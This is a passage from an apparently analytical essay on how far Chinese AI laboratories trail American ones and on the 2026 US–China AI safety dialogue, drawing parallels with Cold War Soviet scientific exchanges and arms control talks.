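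The gap looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' top models in Stanford University's annual survey. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this need not contradict Epoch AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with two Anthropic models. On the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose which results to publish, so they may overstate its model's performance.

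Even the seven-month average is short compared with the roughly three years Soviet physicists took to reach the principle of the hydrogen bomb. But Epoch AI's figures show when a rival matched a model's performance, perhaps by different methods, not how long any particular idea stayed secret. They also leave out unreleased models, so the true American lead may be longer.

The figures do not show whether theft keeps China close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By the earlier calculation, a rival with equally good methods but a tenth of the computing power would trail by roughly ten months. The observed lag is shorter, which suggests the best Chinese laboratories are not far behind in their methods, although some have more computing power than MiniMax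 and Zhipu AI. They could have obtained their methods through theft, distillation, published papers, recruitment or their own research.

Better security would close only some of these routes. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could protect their secrets. If Chinese researchers are mostly finding the same methods themselves, even perfect security would produce a much shorter lead than he expected.

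### The US–China dialogue and the Soviet exchanges

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. In September they set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls the subject "Super Intelligence". President Trump ordered later that month that this term replace "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By November the two governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

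These talks are less likely to leak know-how than the Soviet exchanges were, because officials discuss incidents and tests rather than spending months in each other's laboratories. They also offer less scientific benefit. The private arms control talks that the American and Soviet academies began in the early 1980s are a closer parallel, because they also focused on shared dangers during a period of mistrust. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the AI talks continued despite American accusations that China had stolen AI technology.

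*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks could help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Admiral Inman defended the Soviet exchanges partly on similar grounds. China presumably hopes to learn about the United States too, so the argument does not show which side would gain more.

Cooperation on testing may be the hardest part. Hatz summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on how the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. A test of whether an AI model can help design a weapon, for example, might reveal what the testers know about designing one. Reporting an accident would require less disclosure.

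Open Chinese models also change how reciprocity works. In 1969 British physicists had to take their equipment to Moscow to check a Soviet fusion result. American researchers can download an open Chinese model and test it, while Chinese researchers can usually test the best American models only through paid access. The United States can therefore check some Chinese claims without an agreement, but it can't examine the models that Chinese companies keep private.

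Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. They want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. The Soviet exchanges had produced more than twenty years of personal contacts when the academies' arms control talks began, but the new AI dialogue has had only a few months.
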